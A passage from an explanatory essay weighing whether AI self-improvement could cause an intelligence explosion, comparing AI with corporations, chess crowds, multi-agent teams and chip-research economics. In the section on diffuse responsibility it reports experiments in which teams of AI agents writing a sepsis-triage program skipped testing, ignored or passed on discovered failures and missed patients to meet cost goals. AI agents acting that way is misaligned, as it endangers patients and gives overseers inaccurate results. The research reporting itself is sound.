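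Benthall's broad definition creates a problem for the argument, because it also covers the organisations that develop AI. If AI systems took over the research at one of them and progress then accelerated, the explosion would happen inside a company. The history of companies is therefore evidence only about organisations in which people do most of the thinking.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technology companies behave much like the machine their executives dread, which pursues one goal at everyone else's expense. Charles Stross, another novelist, has called corporations "slow AIs" for similar reasons. These claims are about the goals of corporations, while Naam's argument is about how fast companies improve, so neither depends on the other.

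### Chollet on civilisation

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet applied the argument to civilisation as a whole. He held that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. People use these tools to make better tools, so a self-improving system has existed for thousands of years. He thought its progress had been roughly linear. For instance, he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, although far more people were working on it.

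Chollet attributed this to difficulties that grow along with knowledge. Researchers need longer training and specialise more narrowly, and larger groups have more trouble communicating. When one part of the system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. He expected AI to contribute to scientific progress without changing its pace. He argued that an AI that civilisation had taken centuries to develop could not build its own successor unaided, just as a human could not.

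Much of this depends on the distinction in Jebari and Lundborg's *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of technology. Civilisation has greatly improved its techne while the individuals who use it have stayed much the same, whereas self-improving AI would improve both.

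Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He said that the exponential growth of world economic output refutes the claim that self-improving systems advance only linearly. Chollet could answer that he was talking about science, which can advance linearly while the economy grows exponentially. If equally important discoveries arrive at a steady rate, their number grows linearly, but they may still raise output by a constant percentage each year.

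The amount of effort is more informative. At the growth rates quoted earlier for the whole economy, fifty years would multiply research effort by eight and only double the level of technology. Chollet was right that progress has become harder. But most of the extra researchers came from a growing population and wider access to universities, not from technology, and each took more than twenty years to raise and educate. The history of science therefore lacks the feedback that automated research would have, in which better technology produces more researchers.

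Yudkowsky largely agreed that science had stopped accelerating. He blamed bureaucracy, for which he gave little evidence, and the need for every new person to learn everything from the beginning. The second cause is specific to humans, since a developer can copy a trained AI system with its knowledge intact.

He also used the board game Go to dispute the idea that no single system can outdo a civilisation. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed many centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. This disproves the general rule, but Go is an unusually favourable case. A program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, whereas an AI researcher often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

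Yudkowsky did allow for bottlenecks of this kind. In the MIRI reply, he guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could not run new physical experiments, their field might progress 50 times as fast. He also guessed that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed up the field at most fivefold. Even so, a fiftyfold speed-up would compress ten years of research into about ten weeks, so a loop can lose most of its potential speed to bottlenecks and still be very fast.

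### Three forms of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, roughly the way people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

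*Are corporations superintelligent*, an introductory AI safety article from AISafety.info, says that companies come closest to the collective form of superintelligence. Even that comparison is generous, because Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group. A company does well when its managers can divide a task into pieces that individuals can handle. For example, ten thousand engineers can design the parts of an airliner at the same time.

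Companies are not fast in Bostrom's sense. The AI safety educator Robert Miles explained why in a 2018 video, *Why Not Just: Think of AGI Like a Corporation?* A company can do more work in a day than one person, but it usually takes longer to answer any one question, because people have to meet and wait for approval. A machine with speed superintelligence would answer sooner and produce more.

Miles also explained why hiring more people does little for the quality of a company's thinking. A company can adopt the best idea its staff propose, provided that somebody recognises it, but that idea still has to occur to a human being. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand people picked at random will probably be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Having a thousand times as many people therefore increases the best person's lead over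 the average by only about half. A machine outside the human range could have ideas that would never occur to anyone in a company of any size.

One reader of the AISafety.info article suggested that an organisation's structure could amount to a greater mind, even though each member has only human intelligence. This is possible in principle, since a chess player understands chess even though no single neuron does. Observation can partly settle whether people can combine as well as neurons, and an unusual chess game in 1999 provides some evidence.

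### Kasparov versus the World

On 21 June 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, began a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join the opposing side. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. The two sides took turns, with one move played each day. Kasparov had twelve hours to choose his move. Four players aged 14 to 19 then had twelve hours to write recommendations, and the public had eighteen hours to discuss them and vote. Their side played the move with the most votes, even if it had no majority.

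Microsoft, the host, had reason to fear an embarrassing game, because Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, had easily beaten a crowd of online voters in 1996. Kasparov's opponents had the official recommendations and a public forum to share analysis of possible moves. Some used chess programs, and a group of Russian grandmasters published its own advice.

The World Team's tenth move had never been played in a recorded game. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, found it and persuaded another adviser to support it. It led to a complicated position in which many commentators thought the World Team was doing at least as well as Kasparov. Krush then became the team's unofficial coordinator. She maintained a tree of possible continuations and added ideas and refutations from the forum, so that thousands of people did not have to repeat one another's work. Voters followed her recommendation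 on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth, including one on which the other three advisers all preferred something else.

The coordination broke down in the endgame. On move 51, voters rejected Krush's recommendation, amid claims that someone had cast multiple votes. On move 58, a delay kept her advice off the website. Kasparov won in October after 62 moves and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

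In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky pointed out that Kasparov had beaten a group with thousands of times as much brain matter as he had. He blamed human speech, which is too slow to carry much information between brains, and concluded that people "often just don't agglomerate very efficiently". The game partly supports this, since fifty thousand people, with computers and some very strong players among them, did not outplay the best individual.

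But the crowd came surprisingly close, with a coordinator who was much weaker than Kasparov. The contrast with Karpov's easy win suggests that good organisation made a large difference. Kasparov also had the advantage of consulting two other players at times and, as he later acknowledged, reading the World Team's public forum. One game cannot show how well people pool their abilities in general, and few companies would choose a product by popular vote. But the game does show how a task can be hard to divide. Thousands of people could each examine a different line of play, but somebody still had to judge which of the resulting positions was best, and Kasparov was better at that.

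### Communication

Companies face this problem every day, and it gets worse as they grow. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, give the usual formula for the number of pairs in a group of n members:

n(n − 1)/2

Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand form 499,500. In his 1975 book about managing software projects, *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more people to consult. Companies avoid most of these conversations by having a hierarchy. If everyone except the chief executive has one boss, a thousand people need only 999 reporting lines. But information then has to pass through several managers, who each leave something out.

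Teams of AI systems also seem to have the overhead that Brooks described in teams of people. Wu and colleagues gave software projects to teams of between one and 32 AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks by themselves. They counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose, so beyond eight, total token use grew faster than the team. The researchers used a single model and treated tokens as a measure of efficiency, so the result doesn't show how good the software was.

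Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a larger comparison of 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The number of reasoning steps rose with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a large team more than triples the steps. Teams scored up to 81 per cent higher than a single agent at financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. They scored 39 to 70 per cent lower on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. The average effect across all tasks was close to zero.

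Those figures compare teams and single agents that had the same total computing budget, so every message used computing power that could have gone to reasoning. A company that hires more people, or a developer that runs more copies of a model, adds to the total, so the experiment doesn't show that extra AI workers contribute nothing. It does show that the benefit depends on whether the work can be divided, as it does for people. The gain from teamwork also tended to disappear once a single agent could already complete about 45 per cent of the tasks, which suggests that better models may benefit less from working in teams. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the largest teams had nine agents.

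Communication need not grow as fast as the number of pairs. In the discussion under Benthall's post, one commenter argued that diminishing returns affect every distributed system, because the overhead eventually exceeds the useful work. Another replied that engineers can build systems in which communication grows only in proportion to n log n. Doubling such a system from one million machines to two million adds about 5 per cent to the communication per machine. Search engines and the internet's address system work on this principle. The reply applies to work that splits into mostly independent pieces, and nobody knows how much of AI research splits this way.

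Human groups also differ in how they scale. The same discussion considered work by the physicist Geoffrey West and Luis Bettencourt, who found that profit per employee falls as companies grow, while wages and inventions per head rise by around 15 per cent when a city doubles in size. Critics in the thread objected that a city depends on food and roads from outside, so its figures leave out part of the cost. Still, a company, unlike a city, requires its members to agree on a plan, so the poor returns to size in companies may come more from central coordination than from any general law about groups of minds.

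AI systems also have ways to communicate that people lack. A human expert may take months to explain a subject to a colleague, but an AI agent can hand over its complete notes, and a copy of that agent can start with everything the original had learned. Most AI agents still have to share their conclusions in words, but Kim and colleagues suggest that models might eventually exchange internal representations directly, which could remove much of the overhead measured in their study.

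### Conflicting incentives and diffuse responsibility

A company's employees have interests of their own. A manager may hide bad news to protect a bonus, and departments compete for money. Copies of one AI model do not have separate careers or families, so they might cooperate better, though recent experiments suggest that shared goals are not enough to ensure good cooperation.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents using the same model on consulting and software tasks. In the main results, the teams achieved business goals better but gave less attention to ethical constraints. Agents working on narrow parts of a problem overlooked requirements that applied to the whole.

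Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, Claude models had to write a program to decide which hospital patients needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for detecting cases and a limit on cost, and no program could satisfy both. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's.

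Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it or left it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it for decades in human bystanders. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents across the models. They explained less of the gap on a second task, recommending news articles, where Mythos Preview's teams did nearly as well as the single agent. The researchers found no clear trend towards a smaller gap in more capable models.

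These teams failed because nobody took charge of the overall result, not because they lacked ability. Missing more sepsis cases also saved money, which was one of their stated goals. The agents had the same training and no rival interests, so some of the failings of organisations come from dividing the work, whatever kind of mind does it.

The remedy was also familiar. The teams usually came close to the single agent's standard when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system and the manager wrote down the safety requirements first. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. An AI developer can add such a remedy to every team's instructions at once, whereas a human organisation has to persuade and train its staff. AI groups may inherit many organisational failings but correct them faster, provided that someone notices them.

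### Hiring, copying and speed

A company cannot copy its best employee. If one engineer is as productive as ten others, competitors will try to hire her, and if she leaves, she takes her knowledge with her. Training programmes pass on some of it, but slowly. The company also cannot hire anyone whose ability is above the human range. These two limits, which do not apply to AI, explain much of why a company with more money becomes larger without becoming proportionately cleverer.

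In a blog post answering Naam, the novelist and programmer William Hertling used chess to illustrate the advantage of copying. Perhaps a few thousand people play chess very well, but once a developer has one excellent chess program, millions of computers can run it. He expected human-level AI to spread the same way, even if the first system needed 10,000 computers. With computing power doubling every 18 months, the same system would need about 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. Alternatively, its owner could keep all 10,000 and run it up to 10,000 times faster.

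More efficient software would shorten this timetable. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as in the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier, going from 10,000 computers to one would take about nine years even on unchanged hardware.

Hertling nevertheless agreed with Naam that AI would not improve itself from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, because testing takes time. He imagined an AI with 1,000 ideas for improving itself, each needing ten hours of training and two hours of checks. Testing them one after another would take 1.4 years. He assumed that the AI would occupy 10,000 computers and have no spare machines to test many ideas at once. This assumption has not held up well, because training a modern model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the computers that trained it can run many copies. Developers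 also test many ideas on small models first. But Hertling was right that each improvement needs a test, and that faster thinking does not shorten a training run.

A thousand copies of one model are also less useful than a thousand different people, because the copies are likely to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, agents that worked separately and then pooled their answers succeeded 37 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a single agent with the same total budget. Agents that checked one another's work did about as well as the single agent.

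In the standard research equation, the exponent λ accounts for this duplicated effort. Even at λ = 0.5, a million copies would make research a thousand times as fast. No company has increased its research staff a millionfold, and few could increase it even tenfold in a year.

### Which premise fails

Naam claims that companies are already more intelligent than any individual. This is true of work that managers can divide, but doubtful for work that depends on one very good judgement, as the World Team found. AI research includes both kinds of work, so a company's advantage over a single researcher is smaller than its headcount implies.

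No company has had runaway growth in its capabilities, but only some of the reasons involve intelligence. Companies run out of customers, and their competitors copy them. American courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Many firms also choose to pay profits to shareholders instead of spending them on becoming more capable. An AI developer could run into similar obstacles, but they would be evidence about markets and governments, not about whether intelligence can keep improving itself.

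Only the premise about self-improvement fails. Intel's chips help it design new chips, but they do only part of the work. Suppose that a third of a design project is spent waiting for computers. Chips twice as fast would then shorten the project by a sixth, and infinitely fast chips would shorten it by only a third. The engineers' thinking takes the rest of the time, and better chips don't make them more intelligent. Intel also sells its chips to anyone, including its rivals, so others get much of the benefit. A few years after Naam wrote, Intel lost its manufacturing lead to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

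Yudkowsky argued in the MIRI reply that if any process with some positive feedback counts as self-improving, the world is full of such processes, and they run at very different speeds. A savings account and a nuclear weapon both contain a feedback loop. The speed depends on how strong the feedback is and how long each cycle takes. Companies have weak feedback because most of their intelligence belongs to people they did not design. Their cycles are slow because developing a new chip takes years, and raising and training a new engineer takes decades.

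Taken literally, Naam's conclusion holds up despite this criticism. Superhuman intelligence with some capacity for self-improvement is not enough for an explosion, because the returns parameter in the standard equation must also exceed 1. His baseline also holds up. A single AI as good as one researcher would hardly change the pace of a field that employs thousands, and if AI automated half of their tasks, the other half would remain a bottleneck, just as Intel's engineers are. The comparison with companies stops being reassuring when AI can do nearly all the work and its developers can afford to run very many copies.

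## Moore's law and the rising cost of better chips

Companies improve slowly partly because better chips do not make the engineers who design them more intelligent. If AI did the engineers' work, each improvement in chips would enlarge or speed up the workforce designing the next one. How far this could go depends on how quickly chip research gets harder. Economists have unusually good evidence on this because they have compared the progress of chips with the research behind it, and both sides of the debate can use the same figures.

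### What slowed and what did not

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on an advanced chip doubles about every two years. Thorstad gives counts of 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. That is a 33-million-fold increase, or about 25 doublings in 50 years, as the law predicts. The 2022 figure slightly overstates the trend because it is for an Apple processor that joins two pieces of silicon.

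Clock speed, the number of consecutive steps a chip can take in a second, stopped keeping pace with Moore's law long ago. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz processor in 2004, and the fastest desktop processors twenty years later ran at about 6 gigahertz. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) dates the break to 2004 and notes that transistor density stayed on track. Heat caused the slowdown. Engineers had been lowering the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so chips could switch faster without getting hotter. Eventually they could not lower it much further without the transistors leaking current, and faster switching then produced more heat than a cooling system could remove. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors side by side instead.

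This limit on clock speed did little to hold back AI, because a neural network consists largely of multiplications that thousands of small processors can do at the same time. The limit was also far above the rate at which nerve cells fire, which is at most a few hundred times a second. A 3.8-gigahertz chip takes more than ten million times as many steps, although each step accomplishes much less than the firing of a nerve cell.

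Growth in density is now slowing as well. By TSMC's figures, its N3E manufacturing process packs logic transistors about 1.6 times as tightly as the older N5. According to Tom's Hardware, N2, which went into volume production at the end of 2025, is at most 20 per cent denser than N3E. Two TSMC researchers, Yeap and Lin, still call N2 a full generation's improvement, counting its gains in speed or power use. TSMC promises a little over 20 per cent more density from A14, due in 2028. At that pace, density would double every nine or ten years. Research institutes still expect further shrinking, and Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports on plans for another twelve years of new processes.

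AI developers care more about how much computing a dollar buys, and that is still rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that from early 2023 to the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. The improvement was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 per cent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the company's 2016 P100 chip at 5.5 times the price.

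These figures are for theoretical peak performance, and part of the gain came from a change that designers can make only once. The P100 lacked the dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices that Nvidia introduced a year later. Still, nothing suggests that customers have lost interest in faster chips the way airlines lost interest in faster planes. In Epoch's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025.

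### Eighteen times the research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They treated progress under Moore's law as a constant 35 per cent a year, which is equivalent to doubling every two years with continuous compounding. Counting researchers was harder, because firms publish budgets more often than headcounts. In a working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of American men with degrees to get the number of graduates the money could have hired. In some versions they also used patents to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned semiconductors. At Intel, the semiconductor share of patents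 fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010.

Between 1971 and 2014 this measure of effort rose 18-fold while growth held steady, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. The factor depends on whose research is counted. It ranges from 8 on the narrowest measure of the whole industry to 26 on the broadest, and is around 350 for Intel alone, which in 1971 was a young firm with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research. If the early data leave out firms that later disappeared, the true rise in effort was smaller. Bloom and colleagues tried to limit this error by including once-famous firms such as Fairchild. They assumed steady growth instead of measuring it year by year, but any slowdown would make the fall in productivity steeper.

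### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad makes this finding central to his argument against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Drug companies brought more than forty new drugs to market per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. AI systems doing research might remember more and learn faster than people, but Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems and would remain no matter who worked on them. Even a mild decline in productivity would become severe if it compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

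He adds that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. Faster computers, for example, can speed up chip design only so much, because engineers still need time to think. Better hardware also requires mines, power stations and factories, which nobody could make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Physical limits are a further obstacle. Denser chips are harder to power without overheating. Thorstad also says that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, which overstates how little room is left. Names such as "5-nanometre" are commercial labels, and neighbouring transistor gates in TSMC's 5-nanometre process are about 50 nanometres apart, some 200 times the spacing of silicon atoms. But parts of each transistor are only a few nanometres thick, so his general warning about physical limits is sound.

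Thorstad concludes that the burden of proof is on those who predict an intelligence explosion, though he does not claim to have proved that one is impossible. He argues that growth that keeps accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude would be extraordinary, so predicting it requires extraordinary evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations. He gives the example of a 1960 model that fitted past population growth but predicted that the world's population, now a little over 8 billion, would become infinite in 2026.

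Thorstad finds the evidence offered by Chalmers and Bostrom much too weak. He argues that Chalmers, in using Turing as an example, confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still could not have designed a computer. Thorstad accepts some of Bostrom's scenarios as plausible but modest. An AI could read the whole Library of Congress, for example, but humanity already has that library and has made only limited progress with it. Other scenarios, such as one software insight that yields superintelligence, seem to him to restate the hope that superintelligence will be achieved.

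Thorstad's most specific criticism concerns Moore's law. Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capability every 18 months while the effort spent on them stayed roughly constant, and inferred that improvement gets easier as systems get better. Thorstad disputes both suppositions. He argues that the effort spent on improving chips rose 18-fold, and that hardware growth cannot be used to measure growth in intelligence, because a chip with 33 million times as many transistors does not make a computer 33 million times as intelligent.

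### The same figures as evidence for an explosion

The eighteenfold rise in effort is less discouraging when compared with what it achieved. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the working paper, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. It argues that chips had become 32 million times as dense, so it was hardly surprising that the next doubling took about 25 times as many people. If output were measured in transistors added per chip instead of percentage growth, each researcher in 2014 would have achieved about 165,000 times as much as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge the issue and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title.

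For an intelligence explosion, what matters is whether the research gets harder faster than better chips could enlarge the workforce. The returns parameter, r, makes that comparison, and Bloom's figures are enough to estimate it:

doublings of effort = log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2

doublings of chip density = 43 years / 2 ≈ 21.5

r ≈ 21.5 / 4.2 ≈ 5

Strictly, r uses cumulative effort, but when effort grows by a steady percentage, the cumulative total soon grows at the same rate. The estimate also doesn't depend on how much work researchers duplicate. More duplication lowers λ, but the same history then implies a proportionally lower β, so the ratio λ/β does not change. The choice of effort measure affects the estimate more.

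| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Doublings of effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest industry measure | 8 times | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Main estimate | 18 times | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Broadest industry measure | 26 times | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Intel and AMD only | 352 times | 8.5 | 2.5 |

Every row is well above 1, the value at which growth starts to accelerate. With λ at 1, Bloom and colleagues put β at 0.2 for chips, the lowest positive value in their study. They found a β of more than 3 for the American economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for maize yields. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because strong demand for better chips led the industry to expand its research quickly. Bloom and colleagues name aircraft speed as a technology that probably has a high β, so on their account chips and aircraft speed, the two favourite examples of diminishing returns, are near opposite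 ends of the range.

Thorstad's point about compounding therefore applies to the workforce as well as to the effort required. Over 21.5 doublings of density, the effort needed to keep up the pace rose 18-fold, but a workforce that doubled each time density did would have grown three-million-fold. Thorstad's correction of Bostrom is right but changes the result little. On Bostrom's assumptions, effort proportional to capability makes progress proportional to the square of capability, so the growth exponent, p, is 2. Setting β = 0.2 lowers p to 1.8, and growth still accelerates because p remains above 1.

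The objection about intelligence is harder to answer, because more transistors do not make a program proportionally more intelligent. But its owner can use them to run proportionally more copies, or to run the same copies faster, and the calculation requires only a larger workforce of constant ability. The history of chips could therefore be evidence for an explosion in the amount of research without being evidence for one in the researchers' intelligence.

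### Researchers who run on their own chips

In the simple version of Solomonoff's model, AI researchers run on the chips they design, so successive doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 years and so on, and the series ends after four years. This version leaves out the rising difficulty of each doubling, which can be estimated from Bloom's figures. If each doubling takes 2^0.2, or 1.15, times as much work as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.15, 0.66, 0.38 years and so on, for a total of 4.7 years. The diminishing returns that required 18 times the effort over four decades would therefore delay the end of the series by about eight months.

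Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more careful model than the one usually credited to him. It begins when AI systems together have the capacity of the world's computer scientists, and it has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on new AI systems, and A is a constant chosen so that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years. The first equation means that the community grows faster when computing is cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. Together they give:

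dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because c is squared, the community reaches infinite size in a finite time at any positive rate of spending. At R = 1, developers spend enough in the first year to match the whole human community at starting prices, and Solomonoff estimated that reaching infinite size would take 4.62 years. At a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years, and at a hundredth 21.51 years, which is less than five times as long as at R = 1.

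He wrote that an infinite result usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and he expected the community to become at least 100 times as large in the 11-year case. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He could already see some of the technologies that might come next, but his belief that others would follow them was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

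Yudkowsky reached a similar model through a conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a chart showing Moore's law continuing at its usual pace long after a $1,000 computer exceeded the human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same when minds a billion times as powerful were doing the research. Kurzweil suggested that the work might get harder at the same rate as the researchers got better.

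Yudkowsky thought that would be a remarkable coincidence. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should improve them faster. If people working at constant speed double computing speed in 18 months, researchers running on the new chips should take 9 months for the next doubling and 4.5 for the one after, and computing speed would reach infinity at 36 months. He did not believe these numbers, but he claimed that no reasonable curve of rising difficulty fits both the past and a future without a speed-up. A curve steep enough to prevent a speed-up would imply that human engineers had made much slower progress than they did. Bloom's later data allow a check. If r had been 1 or less, an 18-fold rise in effort would have made chips at most about 18 times as dense by 2014, but the actual gain was about three-million-fold.

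Critics could object that nobody had measured this "difficulty", whereas transistors can be counted. Yudkowsky's best indirect evidence in 2013 was that Intel's research and factory costs were growing exponentially but more slowly than computing power. His colleague Carl Shulman noted that Intel does not employ 343 million people. The study by Bloom and colleagues largely supplies the missing measurement, at least up to 2014.

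Yudkowsky compared views of AI progress using k, a number borrowed from nuclear physics. In his usage, k is how much further improvement results from reinvesting each unit of improvement. If k is below 1, gains from self-improvement fade away. If it is slightly above 1, they build up gradually, and if it is far above 1 and the returns come quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion.

He attributed the middle view to the economist Robin Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. People have long used their discoveries to make more discoveries, and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially, so on this view moving from brains to computers should not change the pattern. One AI would contribute very little compared with an economy of more than seven billion people. AI progress would depend mainly on that economy, and growth would speed up gradually as AI labour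 became cheaper. Hanson doubted that there would be a sudden break or that one system would race ahead of everyone else, but he still expected the economy to double in somewhere between a month and a year.

Chipmaking supports Hanson's point about the importance of the wider economy. According to Clubic's *TSMC moins en verve ?* (2026), only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which cost about $400 million each. An AI developer that wanted better chips would depend on ASML, its suppliers, and a manufacturer such as TSMC. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids this dependence at first because the AI improves by rewriting its own software or getting access to more existing computers.

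### Factories, equipment and the recent slowdown

The value of 5 for r assumes that AI could supply everything the research budgets paid for, including laboratory equipment and materials as well as researchers' work. If equipment stayed fixed while the number of AI researchers grew, each extra researcher would contribute less, which has the same effect as a lower λ. At λ = 0.5, r falls to about 2.5. It falls to 1 only at λ = 0.2, where doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by just 15 per cent. This margin is wide if researchers can partly make up for scarce equipment through better planning and simulation. If every advance requires a fixed number of test chips, equipment becomes a bottleneck and the margin disappears.

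Research budgets also leave out the cost of building factories. A plant for advanced chips costs many billions of dollars, and Clubic reports that TSMC is holding off on buying ASML's newest machines because of their price. A better chip design, unlike a better program, does not improve existing computers. The AI workforce would grow only as factories made new chips and data centres installed them.

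The period Bloom and colleagues studied may also have been unusually favourable, because their data end in 2014, before the recent slowdown in density growth. If research effort has kept doubling about every ten years, density doubling every nine or ten years implies an r of only about 1. Epoch's figure for performance per dollar would imply about 6. Both estimates are rough, and both are too high if firms have expanded their research faster than before, which is likely given how much customers now spend on AI chips. Whether chips still look like a technology that could sustain an explosion therefore depends on which output is measured. Performance per dollar is the better measure for an AI workforce, because it determines how many AI researchers a budget can run.

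Time is the other constraint. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in July 2026 that developing a process such as A14, building the capacity and reaching large-scale production now takes five to seven years, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). TSMC works on several processes at once, so new ones arrive more often than every five to seven years, but they can be late. A16, for example, has moved from late 2026 to 2027 (Semiconductor Engineering, 2026). Faster thinking could shorten the development stage, but it would do less to speed up construction or the installation of machines.

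### Ord's theorem on generation time

Yudkowsky uses a nuclear example to show how much the length of a cycle matters. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first artificial chain reaction, with k at 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, because about 0.6 per cent of them emerged late and the reaction could not grow without them. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

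Ord's paper of August 2026 gives the general rule that AI improving in steps, one for each pass round the loop, cannot reach infinity in a finite number of steps, however strong the feedback. For example, if A starts at 1 and each pass adds A² to it, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. They soon become enormous, but they always remain finite.

Everything then depends on how many steps fit into a given period. If the nth pass takes a generation time of Tₙ and adds ΔAₙ to the system's ability, Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity in finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

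1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
2. The sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. It requires generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time is finite. An example from chips, based on work by the roboticist Hans Moravec, shows why shrinking towards zero is not sufficient. Suppose that the first generation takes two years and that the nth generation of chips is n times as fast as the first. The first four generations take 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 years. A hundred generations take about ten years and a million take about 29, and the total keeps growing without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the first four take 2, 0.5, 0.22 and 0.13 years, and infinitely many take 3.3 years in total.

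Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord imagines a system whose ability is multiplied by 2^A on every pass, but whose generation time shrinks only as 1/n. Although its ability grows very quickly, it never becomes infinite in finite time. Another system adds only 1/n to its ability on each pass, but its generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. Its ability does become infinite in finite time, though only because it completes infinitely many passes.

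No real process could meet the first condition for long, because every kind of improvement takes some minimum time. The table shows what happens to Solomonoff's doublings, which take 2 years, then 1, then 0.5 and so on, when none can be shorter than a given minimum.

| Shortest possible doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |
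| 3 months | 5.25 years | 7.75 years |
| 1 year | 11 years | 21 years |
| 2 years (no speed-up) | 20 years | 40 years |

A minimum doubling time of three months rules out infinite growth but still allows a thousandfold gain in about five years. A minimum of one year, which would be very fast for a new manufacturing process, roughly halves the time human engineers would need for the same gain at their old pace. This is also the best answer to Thorstad's claim that one bottleneck could halt an explosion, because a bottleneck that nobody can speed up limits the pace of progress without necessarily stopping it, and the pace may still be high.

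Because of such a floor, Ord expects growth to speed up, settle into a fast exponential and then level off. If each pass adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the middle phase is linear.

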